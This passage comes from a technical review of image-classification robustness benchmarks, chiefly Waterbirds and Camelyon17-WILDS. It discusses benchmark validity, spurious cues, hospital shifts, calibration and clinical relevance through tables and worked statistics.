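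K changed as intended when Bell and colleagues altered Waterbirds. It rose when they strengthened the correlation between bird type and background or added noise to the birds, and fell when they added noise to the backgrounds. Replacing the reweighted network with one trained by group DRO gave almost the same values, with a correlation of 0.97.

They measured convergent validity by correlating the methods' scores on each pair of benchmarks and checking whether the correlation fell as the difference in K grew. A benchmark's convergent validity is how steeply the correlation falls.

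| Benchmark | K | ERM failure | Discriminative power | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 |
| CelebA (celebrity faces) | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG (objects on varied backgrounds) | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
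| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |

Waterbirds shares the highest convergent validity with Citybirds. Its agreement with another benchmark falls by about 0.41 for each unit of difference between their K values. ImageNetBG fails all three tests. ERM does about equally well on all of its groups, which leaves other methods little to improve. SubpopBench has no background labels for ImageNetBG, so the classes serve as its groups.

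NICO++ has a K of −0.47, even though ERM's accuracy varies across its groups with a standard deviation of 11.1 points. Something other than a spurious correlation seems to make its worst groups hard. NICO++'s K is 1.79 below that of Waterbirds, so under this theory the two benchmarks should disagree. If the theory is right, the reversal is a reason not to average the two scores, but it is not evidence that Waterbirds is a bad test of shortcuts.

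### Weak points in the argument

Waterbirds' good result depends partly on Citybirds, a dataset Bell and colleagues built to check their approach. They made it with the program that generates Waterbirds, keeping the group sizes but replacing the land and water scenes with rural and urban ones. Such similar datasets unsurprisingly have the same K and rank methods alike. But each counts as evidence for the other's validity, because Citybirds supplies the point with zero difference in K when Bell and colleagues calculate the slope for Waterbirds. Agreement between near copies shows that a result is repeatable, but not that Waterbirds predicts performance on other shortcuts. A slope calculated without Citybirds would be better evidence on that question.

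The best method differed even between Waterbirds and Citybirds. In the paper's own runs, LISA, which blends pairs of training images, did best on Waterbirds, while reweighting did best on Citybirds, two points ahead of LISA.

K may also reflect class imbalance, because reweighting by group corrects that as well as the spurious correlation. A dataset with one rare class could therefore have a high K. CheXpert has a slightly higher K than Waterbirds, but Yang and colleagues list it under class and attribute imbalance, not spurious correlation. MetaShift, which they list under spurious correlation alone, has a K of only 0.18. But Animals vs. Plants has exactly the same group sizes as Waterbirds and a K of 0.22, so imbalance is not enough to produce a high K.

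Calculating K requires group labels, both to reweight the training images and to find the worst test group. Anyone with those labels could also compare several methods directly on their own data. K takes only two trained networks, so it would save computing time but not labelling.

This requirement also excludes Camelyon17-WILDS, which has no labels for the feature that misleads a classifier. Bell and colleagues did correlate the published scores across the WILDS datasets and reported similar disagreement. Those scores cover only the four methods that Koh and colleagues tested, and a correlation across four methods must exceed 0.95 in absolute value to be statistically significant. Differences between random seeds could easily change how the four methods rank on Camelyon17-WILDS. Zamanitajeddin and colleagues provide better evidence by comparing 30 methods on three pathology tasks, where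 self-supervised pretraining and stain augmentation consistently did best.

### Choosing a method by the most similar benchmark

Bell and colleagues recommend choosing a method for a new dataset by calculating the dataset's K, finding the valid benchmark with the nearest K, and using the method that does best on that benchmark. They tested this by treating each benchmark in turn as the new dataset. They also tried it on Dollar Street, a collection of household photographs from around the world, using 42 kinds of object and treating geographic regions as the groups.

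The table compares three ways of choosing a method. The first is to take the method with the best average over all benchmarks, which is group DRO. The second is to take the best average over valid benchmarks only, which gives ReSample, a method that draws images from small groups more often. The third is to take the winner on the nearest benchmark.

| New dataset | All benchmarks | Valid benchmarks | Nearest benchmark |
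|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 87.2% | 85.4% | 87.4% |
| CheXpert | 71.8% | 74.2% | 74.0% |
| Citybirds | 89.5% | 88.2% | 88.5% |
| Coloured MNIST (digits) | 70.8% | 71.0% | 71.1% |
| MetaShift | 75.9% | 80.0% | 72.3% |
| NICO++ | 33.3% | 35.6% | 35.6% |
| Waterbirds | 84.8% | 85.6% | 86.7% |
| Dollar Street | 58.7% | 58.8% | 59.3% |
| Average | 71.5% | 72.3% | 71.8% |

The nearest benchmark gave the best result on four datasets and tied for best on a fifth. Bell and colleagues count this as support for the recipe, but most of the gains are small. On average the recipe did half a point worse than always using ReSample, because its choice for MetaShift was poor. The Waterbirds result is also a favourable case, since its nearest benchmark is Citybirds.

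On Dollar Street, the recipe improved on the usual practice by 0.6 points, which is too little to show that it works. Dollar Street's low K may be the more useful finding. Image classifiers do worse on photographs from non-Western regions, but if a spurious correlation isn't the main cause, methods developed on Waterbirds are unlikely to help much. Bell and colleagues make this point.

The results also support the simpler advice to rebalance the data or the loss. Four methods that do this had high worst-group accuracy on most of the benchmarks, with little variation: group DRO, reweighting, resampling and CRT (which refits the last layer on balanced data).

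### Which shifts the methods help with

SubpopBench gives a more specific account of when a Waterbirds result should carry over. Yang and colleagues treat an image as a combination of core features $x_{\text{core}}$, such as the bird, and an attribute *a*, such as the background. The probability of a label is then a product of three factors:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y)$$

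The first factor is the evidence from the bird, which stays the same between training and test. The second is the evidence from the background, and the third is how common the label is. For a waterbird on land, the second and third both favour the wrong answer.

A spurious correlation distorts the second factor and class imbalance distorts the third. The framework's other two kinds of shift are attribute imbalance, where some attributes are rare in training, and attribute generalisation, where some are missing. Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models and measured how worst-group accuracy changed when they balanced the data for one part of the network at a time.

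| Kind of shift | Balancing while training the features | Balancing while training the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 points | +8.1 points |
| Class imbalance | −0.2 points | +11.9 points |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 points | 0.0 points |
| Attribute generalisation | −0.4 points | −0.4 points |

Balancing the last layer, which works well on Waterbirds, also helps on other datasets with a spurious correlation or unequal classes, but not on those with the other two kinds of shift. Camelyon17-WILDS is closest to one of these, attribute generalisation, because the test hospital supplies no training images. A method's success on Waterbirds is therefore little reason to expect it to succeed on Camelyon17-WILDS, where group DRO scored no higher than ERM in the WILDS baselines.

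Agreement between benchmarks also depends on the metric. On several SubpopBench datasets, models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, so a larger share of their positive predictions was wrong for some class or group. A method can find more rare cases by predicting the rare class more often, and worst-group accuracy alone may not reflect the additional false positives.

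### Cues that networks learn more slowly

The cue in Waterbirds is also easy to learn. In *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023) point out that the standard datasets have two classes, four groups and a simple cue that networks learn very early in training. Methods that rely on a network's early errors, such as Just Train Twice, may therefore fail on datasets where networks take longer to learn the cue.

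To test this, the researchers built SpuCoSun, in which a model classifies scenes into four types and the misleading cue is an object added by an image generator. In the fast version, nearly all the recreational scenes in the training data contain a golf ball. In the slow version, nearly all contain a golf ball, a basketball or a tennis ball, which a network takes longer to learn because the cue is more varied. Just Train Twice scored 63.5% on the worst group with the fast cue and 55.8% with the slow one. Group balancing, which uses the true group labels, did better with the slow cue, rising from 64.4% to 69.9%.

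They also built SpuCoAnimals from ordinary ImageNet photographs. Its four classes are landbirds, waterbirds, small dogs and large dogs. UrbanCars, an existing dataset, has two misleading cues at once. The table gives worst-group accuracy and uses the slow version of SpuCoSun.

| Method | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | SpuCoAnimals | SpuCoSun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 80.1% | 56.8% | 39.0% | 29.3% |
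| Just Train Twice | 83.1% | 68.3% | 57.4% | 55.8% |
| SPARE (infers groups early in training) | 91.6% | 80.5% | 61.6% | 62.2% |
| Deep feature reweighting | 90.6% | 81.9% | 66.5% | 67.3% |
| Group DRO | 85.7% | 78.9% | 67.1% | 65.5% |
| Group balancing | 88.1% | 82.7% | 69.9% | 69.9% |

SPARE came first of nine methods on Waterbirds but seventh on both SpuCoAnimals and SpuCoSun. This reversal is more informative than the one with NICO++ because all of these datasets contain a deliberate spurious correlation and their test groups have hundreds of images. Across the nine methods, the rank correlation with Waterbirds is about 0.8 for UrbanCars, 0.5 for SpuCoAnimals and 0.4 for SpuCoSun. Still, every method beat ERM on every dataset in the table, so the Waterbirds results correctly showed which methods help, though they were a less reliable guide to which helps most.

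Harder cues only partly explain the lower scores on the new datasets. SpuCoSun has 16 groups, and the lowest of 16 accuracies tends to be lower than the lowest of four. Joshi and colleagues also started from CLIP-pretrained networks for their own datasets and ImageNet-pretrained networks for the older ones. They acknowledge that changing the number of classes or groups inevitably changes other things about the data. Comparing fast and slow cues avoids these problems because the two versions of SpuCoSun differ only in the added objects.

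Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) responded to the same limits with *Spawrious*, a dataset of about 152,000 generated images of dog breeds on different backgrounds. Some of its tests link a group of breeds to a group of backgrounds, whereas Waterbirds links each class to one type of background.

### Benchmarks that reward shortcuts

A benchmark can fail more fundamentally if the spurious feature still helps models predict the labels in its test data. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, observe that ERM often has the highest accuracy on out-of-distribution (OOD) benchmarks. They also observe that models with higher in-distribution accuracy usually have higher OOD accuracy, the straight-line pattern that Miller and colleagues described. One would expect neither if spurious features did much harm.

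Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that many of these benchmarks lack a shift that makes the spurious feature harmful. They call such benchmarks misspecified and derive the conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on the feature. A related paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, gives one condition: in the test data, the feature's correlation with the label must reverse, or its signal must become weak enough relative to the noise.

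A small example illustrates how weak is weak enough. Let the label *y* be +1 or −1, and let a model see two numbers, each equal to *y* plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The first number is the intended feature and the second is the spurious one. In the test data, the second becomes *my* plus noise, where *m* is the strength that remains. The best rule on the training data adds the two numbers and takes the sign. With Φ as the cumulative normal distribution, the test accuracies are

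$$\text{both features: } \Phi\!\left(\frac{1+m}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \qquad\qquad \text{intended feature only: } \Phi(1) = 84.1\%$$

| Remaining strength *m* | Accuracy with both features |
|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 92.1% |
| 0.7 | 88.5% |
| 0 (no correlation) | 76.0% |
| −1 (full reversal) | 50.0% |

Ignoring the spurious feature raises a model's score only if *m* is below about 0.41. At 0.7 the correlation has weakened noticeably, but a model that uses it still scores higher than one that ignores it. On a benchmark with this shift, ERM would score higher than a method that successfully removed the shortcut.

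Salaudeen and colleagues found the straight line in most of the leading OOD datasets they examined, and they take it as a sign of misspecification. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), they recommend benchmarks without this pattern and warn that averaging over datasets can hide important differences.

### How the two benchmarks fare

Waterbirds meets the condition by design. Across the whole test set, the background is unrelated to the type of bird (*m* = 0), and in the two mismatched groups the correlation is fully reversed. A model that ignores the background therefore has a clear advantage in worst-group accuracy. The networks that Izmailov and colleagues trained with ERM are consistent with this, since many scored near 20% on the worst group whatever their average accuracy. The benchmark's average accuracy does not meet the condition,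 because it weights the groups by their training proportions.

Camelyon17-WILDS is harder to judge. Its ID and OOD accuracies do not lie on a straight line, and *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes* (2022) reports that higher ID accuracy goes with lower OOD accuracy on this dataset. One would expect this if networks learned something at the training hospitals that misled them at the test hospital. The experiments on colour also suggest this, especially the one in which the network of Tellez and colleagues ranked Utrecht's patches in the wrong order.

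However, the lack of a straight line does not prove that a benchmark is well specified. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that noisy data combined with nuisance features can also break the line. In Camelyon17-WILDS, the small number of test slides may contribute too.

Colour is also an unusual spurious feature. By Salaudeen and colleagues' definition, removing a shortcut should lower accuracy somewhat on familiar data. Camelyon17-WILDS does give higher scores to models that ignore colour, but when Gao and colleagues added stain colour jitter, accuracy rose at the training hospitals as well as at the test hospital.

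Researchers can create the missing trade-off by changing how they sample the slides. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) uses a version of Camelyon17 in which one hospital's images are pinker, the other's are more purple, and cancer is correlated with the hospital. A network can then use the tint to predict the label, much as it uses the background in Waterbirds. Results from this version cannot be compared with WILDS scores, because WILDS balances the labels within each hospital.

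### Replies to the misspecification argument

One reply is that mild shifts are common enough to deserve benchmarks of their own. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) compares a linear regression that uses only the causal feature with one that uses every feature. The full model did better when the other features kept their relation to the outcome, and worse when that relation reversed. If a classifier will face only shifts that preserve this relation, its developers are right to follow a benchmark on which ERM scores best. Such a benchmark is misspecified only as a test of whether methods remove harmful shortcuts.

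Another reply is that a straight line for a whole test set can hide failures within it. A follow-up study, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), introduces OODSelect, a method that searches a test set for examples on which models with higher ID accuracy do worse. It found coherent subsets of this kind in widely used benchmarks, some containing more than half of the OOD test set. A benchmark that looks misspecified overall may therefore still contain a useful test.

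A search over thousands of images can also find such a subset by chance, so the pattern should be checked on models that were not used in the search. Waterbirds needs no search, because its background labels already identify the images on which the shortcut fails. Camelyon17-WILDS has no equivalent labels, and a method like OODSelect could help find such patches at its test hospital.

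## What the scores say about use in real settings

Waterbirds represents tasks where an object usually appears in the same surroundings, such as recognising animals in photographs. Camelyon17-WILDS represents the use of a tumour detector at a hospital whose images were not in its training data. The real tasks differ from the benchmarks in ways that limit what the scores can predict.

### What the makers intended

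Koh and colleagues worked with specialists in each field to design the splits and metric of every WILDS dataset, aiming to match a real scenario. They chose domain generalisation where new sources of data keep appearing, or where collecting data from each source is expensive. Patient data is expensive to collect from every hospital, so a developer may have to train on a few hospitals and hope that the model works at the rest.

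The shift in Camelyon17-WILDS is realistic, but classifying balanced patches is a simplified task. Koh and colleagues call the dataset a "controlled testbed" for methods that can learn to tolerate stain variation.

Waterbirds is less realistic than Camelyon17-WILDS but more controlled. Koh and colleagues defend such datasets because the cause of a failure is easier to find when a test changes one thing at a time. They also mention a case where a lesson from a synthetic shift carried over to a real one: training on artificially blurred images improved accuracy on photographs that were really blurry. On this view, Waterbirds can be useful without resembling a real task, as long as researchers can learn from it how a training method handles a known misleading cue. But without that resemblance, its scores do not predict accuracy on real tasks.

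### Models that never trained on Waterbirds

In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) showed Waterbirds images to three multimodal language models, which answer written questions about pictures. They asked the models whether each image contained a waterbird, and listed the birds that count as one. They did not train the models on the benchmark's skewed training set for this test, so any tendency to associate water with waterbirds came from the models' general training.

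| Model | Waterbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Landbirds on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 94.6% | 81.4% | 64.0% | 96.0% |
| LLaVA | 59.3% | 13.2% | 77.4% | 99.8% |
| Llama | 94.3% | 79.9% | 39.0% | 70.9% |

All three models did worse when bird and background conflicted. Hosseini and colleagues take this as a sign that the models rely on spurious correlations. They also warn that such models may make mistakes because the Waterbirds pictures are artificial and unlike the images the models were trained on, and they consider the benchmark a poor guide to how the models behave in practice.

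The models' answers suggest that the background matters. LLaVA answered "yes" for 59% of waterbirds on water but only 13% on land, and for 23% of landbirds on water but under 1% on land. Changing the background affected its answers more than changing the bird did. Qwen and Llama also answered "yes" more often for birds on water, by 13 to 14 percentage points for waterbirds and 32 for landbirds.

Every image is a composite, so general difficulty with composites would not by itself make "yes" more common over water. The pasting could still contribute, for instance if a bird is harder to make out in a scene where it would never occur. Testing the models on the same cut-outs against plain grey, and on real photographs of birds in unusual places, would help separate the effect of the pasting from that of the background.

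The worst group also differs between models. LLaVA did worst on waterbirds on land, while Qwen and Llama did worst on landbirds on water. Waterbirds on land are especially hard for a network trained on Waterbirds because the training set has only 56 such images. The worst group therefore depends on the training data as well as the cue, so developers can't use a Waterbirds result to predict which cases a model trained on other data will get wrong.

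### Cues that nobody has labelled

In ordinary photographs, misleading cues arise naturally, several at a time, in varying strength and without labels. Hosseini and colleagues built an automatic way to find them. For each kind of object, they use the language model GPT-4 to list things that often appear nearby. After some filtering, an object detector scores every photograph for each listed item. They then compare how often a model recognises the object in the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring photographs, and keep the cue with the largest gap.

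They tested this with five models on COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes. Averaged across object types, recognition was 10 to 20 percentage points lower without the strongest cue. GPT-4o-mini had the largest drop, from 88.0% to 67.6%. Cues also led models to report objects that were absent. When an object was absent, GPT-4o-mini reported it in 11.2% of photographs with the strongest cue and 1.4% of those without it.

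The problem that Waterbirds isolates therefore seems to occur in real photographs too, but the size of these gaps is harder to interpret. Picking the largest of many gaps exaggerates the effect somewhat, though the researchers found larger gaps than a random baseline would give. Natural photographs also differ in more than their backgrounds. Llama recognised fire hydrants 96% of the time in street scenes and 83% in unusual places such as a warehouse, but a hydrant in a warehouse may also be smaller, darker or partly hidden. In Waterbirds, the birds on each background are otherwise alike on average, so a difference in accuracy between backgrounds has fewer possible explanations.

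Natural cues also vary in degree. A street may fill a photograph or be just visible at its edge, so someone has to decide which photographs count as having the cue. When Hosseini and colleagues included less extreme photographs, the gap shrank, levelling off at about 60 photographs at each end of the ranking. Worst-group accuracy would depend on the same kind of choice.

Dividing data into groups becomes impractical when there are several cues. With two labels and five cues that are each present or absent, there are 64 groups. A training set the size of Waterbirds would have 75 images per group on average, and many of the rarer combinations would probably have none. Someone would then have to decide which cues matter most before using methods that balance groups or choose settings by worst-group accuracy.

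Telling a model about the cue did not solve the problem either. On ImageNet photographs selected for strong misleading cues, Qwen2-VL had a gap of 6.2 points with an ordinary question and 8.1 points when the question named the strongest cue and warned against relying on it. A simple classifier trained on features from the image-processing part of a model had a similar gap, so the bias does not come only from the language part.

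### When the hospital predicts the disease

Waterbirds tests how well a model classifies images when a cue is misleading, and Camelyon17-WILDS tests how well it classifies images from a new hospital. Real data can have both problems at once, as in the pneumonia study that Geirhos and colleagues use as an example of a shortcut.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health and 1.0% at Indiana.

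The researchers trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH together. On new X-rays from the same two hospital systems, its area under the ROC curve was 0.931. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without looking at any of them, gave 0.861. Ranking by hospital system can't help within a single system, where the network's area was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. On X-rays from Indiana, which weren't in the training data, the area was 0.815.

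Another network recognised the hospital for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays. The metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient helped, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

Zech and colleagues tested how the difference in prevalence affected the network by assembling groups of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH. Every group had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, but the groups differed in how the cases were split between the two systems. The table gives areas under the ROC curve.

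| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | Test on the same two systems | Test on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network did on X-rays from familiar hospitals and the worse it did on those from Indiana. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia, but the gap between familiar and new hospitals was statistically significant in all four unbalanced groups.

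The middle row resembles Camelyon17-WILDS, where each hospital has the same share of tumour patches. The other rows add the kind of correlation found in Waterbirds. Reweighting by group, a standard remedy used on Waterbirds, could help in those rows if each combination of hospital and diagnosis were a group. The reweighted training data would resemble the middle row, but the network would still have to classify patches from an unfamiliar hospital.

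Pooling the hospitals may have helped. The network trained on both systems had a higher area under the curve at Indiana (0.815) than networks trained on Mount Sinai alone (0.756) or NIH alone (0.725), although the confidence intervals overlap. The main danger was that a developer who tested the pooled network only on the hospitals it was trained on would have expected 0.931 at Indiana.

Zech and colleagues also describe a shortcut that testing at a new hospital might not reveal. X-rays of a collapsed lung often show the chest tube that doctors use to treat it. A network that relies on the tube could do well at every hospital yet miss untreated patients, who are the ones who need a diagnosis. A test like Waterbirds could reveal this if someone recorded which X-rays show a tube, because it would score collapsed lungs without tubes as a separate group.

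### From a patch score to a clinical decision

Half of the patches in Camelyon17-WILDS contain tumour, which is far more than on a typical slide. Let sensitivity be the share of tumour patches that a classifier detects, specificity the share of normal patches that it labels as normal, and π the share of patches with tumour. The share of its "tumour" labels that are correct, called precision, is then

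$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi}{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi + (1 - \text{specificity})(1 - \pi)}$$

A classifier with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a precision of 90% on the benchmark, where half the patches contain tumour. Its precision falls to 32% if 5% of patches contain tumour, and to about 8% if 1% do. At 1%, 10,000 patches include 100 with tumour. The classifier finds 90 of these but also labels 990 normal patches as tumour. Its accuracy is 90% in all three cases.

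In a real X-ray study, Zech and colleagues set their network's threshold separately for each hospital so that it detected 95% of pneumonia cases. Its precision was 49.1% at Mount Sinai and 1.5% at NIH. Specificity was also lower at NIH, but matching Mount Sinai's would have raised precision to only about 2%, because pneumonia was much rarer at NIH.

A pathologist needs an answer for the slide and the patient, so software has to combine its predictions for thousands of patches. If a healthy slide has 10,000 patches, 90% specificity would produce about 1,000 false alarms. Software that flagged a slide whenever any patch looked like tumour would therefore flag practically every healthy slide. Leaving half of them unflagged would require an error rate of about 0.007% on normal patches, if errors were independent. Real systems combine patch predictions in better ways, but a patch benchmark does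 not test how well those methods work.

In *Aligning Cellular Sheaves with Classifier Attention for Interpretable Weakly-Supervised Pathology Localization*, Lalwani, Bhat and Shah (2026) trained a model on 270 whole slides from CAMELYON16, an earlier competition on lymph-node metastases, using one label per slide instead of tumour outlines. The model gives each patch an attention weight, which sets how much the patch counts towards the slide's classification. The researchers measured how well these weights ranked tumour patches above normal ones within a slide. The average area under the ROC curve was 0.953 on the CAMELYON16 test slides and, without retraining, 0.955 on 44 slides from CAMELYON17.

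This is good evidence that the ranking carries over from one dataset to the other, although it comes from a single training run. The comparison does not measure false alarms on healthy slides, because every slide contained tumour. The area can also be high even when many of the top-ranked patches are normal. On CAMELYON16, 37% of the 50 highest-ranked patches on an average slide were normal, perhaps partly because some slides had fewer than 50 tumour patches. The standard deviation across the CAMELYON17 slides was 0.099, so the model must have done much worse than average on a few of them.

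Accuracy on balanced data also gives equal weight to a missed tumour patch and a false alarm. A classifier with 99% sensitivity and 81% specificity would be 90% accurate on the benchmark, and so would one with these figures reversed. In 10,000 patches, 1% of which contain tumour, the first would miss 1 tumour patch and raise 1,881 false alarms, while the second would miss 19 and raise 99. The first is preferable only if missing a tumour patch is more than 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

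Real networks can be just as unbalanced. Siddique and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet that was 58.9% accurate at the hospital WILDS uses for validation. It labelled 92.6% of normal patches correctly but found only 25.3% of tumour patches. Their own classifier labelled almost as many normal patches correctly, 92.2%, and found 76.7% of tumour patches. A user might fix much of the ResNet's imbalance by lowering its threshold for labelling a patch as tumour, but would need labelled patches from the new hospital to know how far to lower it.

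### Calibration at a new hospital

Choosing a threshold is easier when a model's probabilities are calibrated, which means that about 80% of the patches it rates at 80% really contain tumour. A common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts *N* predictions into bins by predicted probability and compares each bin's average prediction with its actual share of tumour:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\,\text{actual share}_b - \text{average prediction}_b\,\right|$$

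Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin *b*.

Koyun tested eight large pretrained models, seven of them built for pathology, across the five CAMELYON17 hospitals. He fitted a logistic regression to each model's features at one hospital and tested it at each of the others, giving 20 train-test pairs. The models ranked patches well. With all 14,000 training patches, the average area under the ROC curve ranged from 0.885 for CLIP, the only general-purpose model, to 0.996 for Virchow2.

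Calibration depended mostly on the hospital where the model was tested. The average calibration error had a standard deviation of 0.043 across test hospitals and 0.020 across training hospitals. For the area under the curve, both figures were 0.008. A developer who finds good calibration at one new hospital therefore cannot assume it at the next, even if the model ranks patches equally well at both.

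More training labels usually improved calibration at the new hospital. Calibration error rose with the number of labels in only 10 of the 160 combinations of model and hospital pair, and 8 of those 10 involved CLIP. Koyun also tried temperature scaling, which divides a model's log-odds by a constant to make its probabilities more or less extreme. When he chose the constant using data from the training hospital, scaling made calibration worse at the new hospital in 16% of cases.

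Half of the patches from every hospital in these results contain tumour, and a model calibrated at that share will be miscalibrated if the share changes. A calibrated probability of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. If only 1% of patches contained tumour and they otherwise looked the same, the odds would be 99 times lower, or 1 to 11, and the correct probability would be about 8%. A hospital that knows its own share of tumour patches can correct for this, but without the correction the model would greatly overstate the risk. Koyun notes that his results describe models under benchmark conditions and do not show that the models are ready for clinical use.

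### Noticing a drop after deployment

Hospitals rarely have labels for new slides, so they need ways to detect a drop in a model's accuracy without them. Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, tested two kinds of warning sign on Camelyon17-WILDS. They used PathGen-CLIP, a model trained on pathology images and captions but not on this dataset, and kept its parameters fixed. It classifies each patch by comparing the image with a short description of a tumour patch and one of a normal patch.

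By standard measures of distance, image patches from the validation and test hospitals differed from those of the three training hospitals at least 25 times as much as random samples from the training hospitals did. Guan and Zhou also confirm that neither the validation nor the test hospital used the same make of scanner as the training hospitals.

Both hospitals would have triggered an alarm, but the model got worse only at the validation hospital, where the area under the ROC curve fell by about 0.25. At the test hospital, the area rose by 0.03 to 0.06, even though that hospital's patches look the most unusual. A striking change in appearance is therefore a poor guide to how much a particular model's performance will drop.

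The other sign is a change in the model's confidence. If $p_i$ is the predicted probability of tumour for patch *i*, one version of the measure is

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{2}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} |p_i - 0.5|$$

Confidence is 0 if every prediction is 50% and 1 if every prediction is 0% or 100%. Compared with the training hospitals, confidence fell by 0.05 to 0.06 at the validation hospital and rose by 0.09 to 0.12 at the test hospital, in line with the changes in performance.

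Two hospitals are too few to establish a rule. Guan and Zhou divided each hospital's images into 20 batches, and the result held in all of them, but batches from the same ten slides are not independent evidence. Half the images in every batch also showed tumour. In practice, if the model tends to be more confident about one class than the other, its confidence could change simply because more patients had cancer that month.

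The measure would also miss a model that is confidently wrong. A model that gives normal patches a 90% probability of tumour and tumour patches 10% has the same confidence as one that does the reverse. Something similar can happen at a new hospital, as when Tellez and colleagues' network ranked Utrecht's patches in the wrong order. Checking a small labelled sample at regular intervals would guard against this, though it would take some of a pathologist's time.

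### Whether leading methods carry over

The WILDS camera-trap dataset is a natural comparison for Waterbirds. It contains 203,029 photographs from 323 automatic wildlife cameras. The model has to identify the species in each photograph or label the frame as empty, and it is tested on photographs from cameras not used in training. Each camera always has the same background and tends to photograph the same animals, so Koh and colleagues expect networks to associate particular backgrounds with particular species.

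The scores are macro F1, which combines precision and sensitivity for each species and averages over species, so rare animals count as much as common ones. ERM scored 47.0 at familiar cameras and 31.0 at new ones. Group DRO, which beat ERM by a wide margin when Sagawa and colleagues tested both on Waterbirds, scored 23.9 at new cameras. Training with equal weight on every species gave 26.2. Group DRO's 7.1-point deficit to ERM is about five standard errors over three seeds, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

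The comparison does not repeat the Waterbirds experiment under equivalent conditions. Koh and colleagues treated each camera as a group, instead of each combination of species and background, and gave group DRO the settings they had tuned for ERM. The training set also had no images from the new cameras, so group DRO could not give them more weight. But a developer with camera-trap photographs would face the same obstacles, and could not have foreseen them from a high Waterbirds score.

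For Camelyon17-WILDS, the closest evidence comes from Zamanitajeddin and colleagues, who ran the same 30 methods on Camelyon17 and two other pathology tasks. One of those two uses HISTOPANTUM, their collection of 281,142 patches from American slides of bowel, uterus, ovary and stomach cancer. Each test uses a cancer type that was absent from training. The table gives F1 scores.

| Method | Camelyon17-WILDS patches | HISTOPANTUM |
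|---|---|---|
| Stain augmentation | 96.1% (1st) | 87.3% (3rd) |
| CORAL | 95.9% (2nd) | 78.0% (23rd) |
| ERM | 95.4% (3rd) | 77.6% (joint 24th) |
| Self-supervised pretraining | 95.2% (5th) | 91.7% (1st) |

The best method on Camelyon17 was also among the best on the new cancers in HISTOPANTUM, and it came second on the third task, recognising dividing cells. CORAL and ERM did not keep their places. Across the 28 methods that trained successfully on Camelyon17, a method's rank there barely predicted its rank on HISTOPANTUM (rank correlation about −0.07). One reason is that most methods scored between 93% and 96% on Camelyon17, so small differences decided their order.

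The size of a method's gain also differed between the datasets. Stain augmentation beat ERM by 0.7 points on Camelyon17 and by 9.7 points on HISTOPANTUM. Zamanitajeddin and colleagues acknowledge that self-supervised pretraining had an unfair advantage on HISTOPANTUM because the pretraining data included patches from the same archive.

This comparison changes the country, the organ and the type of cancer at once, so it does not isolate the effect of new hospitals on the original task. All five CAMELYON17 hospitals are Dutch, so a closer test would use lymph nodes from breast cancer patients in other countries. It would also have to leave the tumour share unchanged and fix the threshold in advance. Zech and colleagues recommend trying diagnostic systems in real use at a variety of sites to measure how they change the accuracy of diagnoses. The studies by Koyun, by Guan and Zhou, and by Zamanitajeddin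 and colleagues did not measure this, because they all scored models on stored patches.
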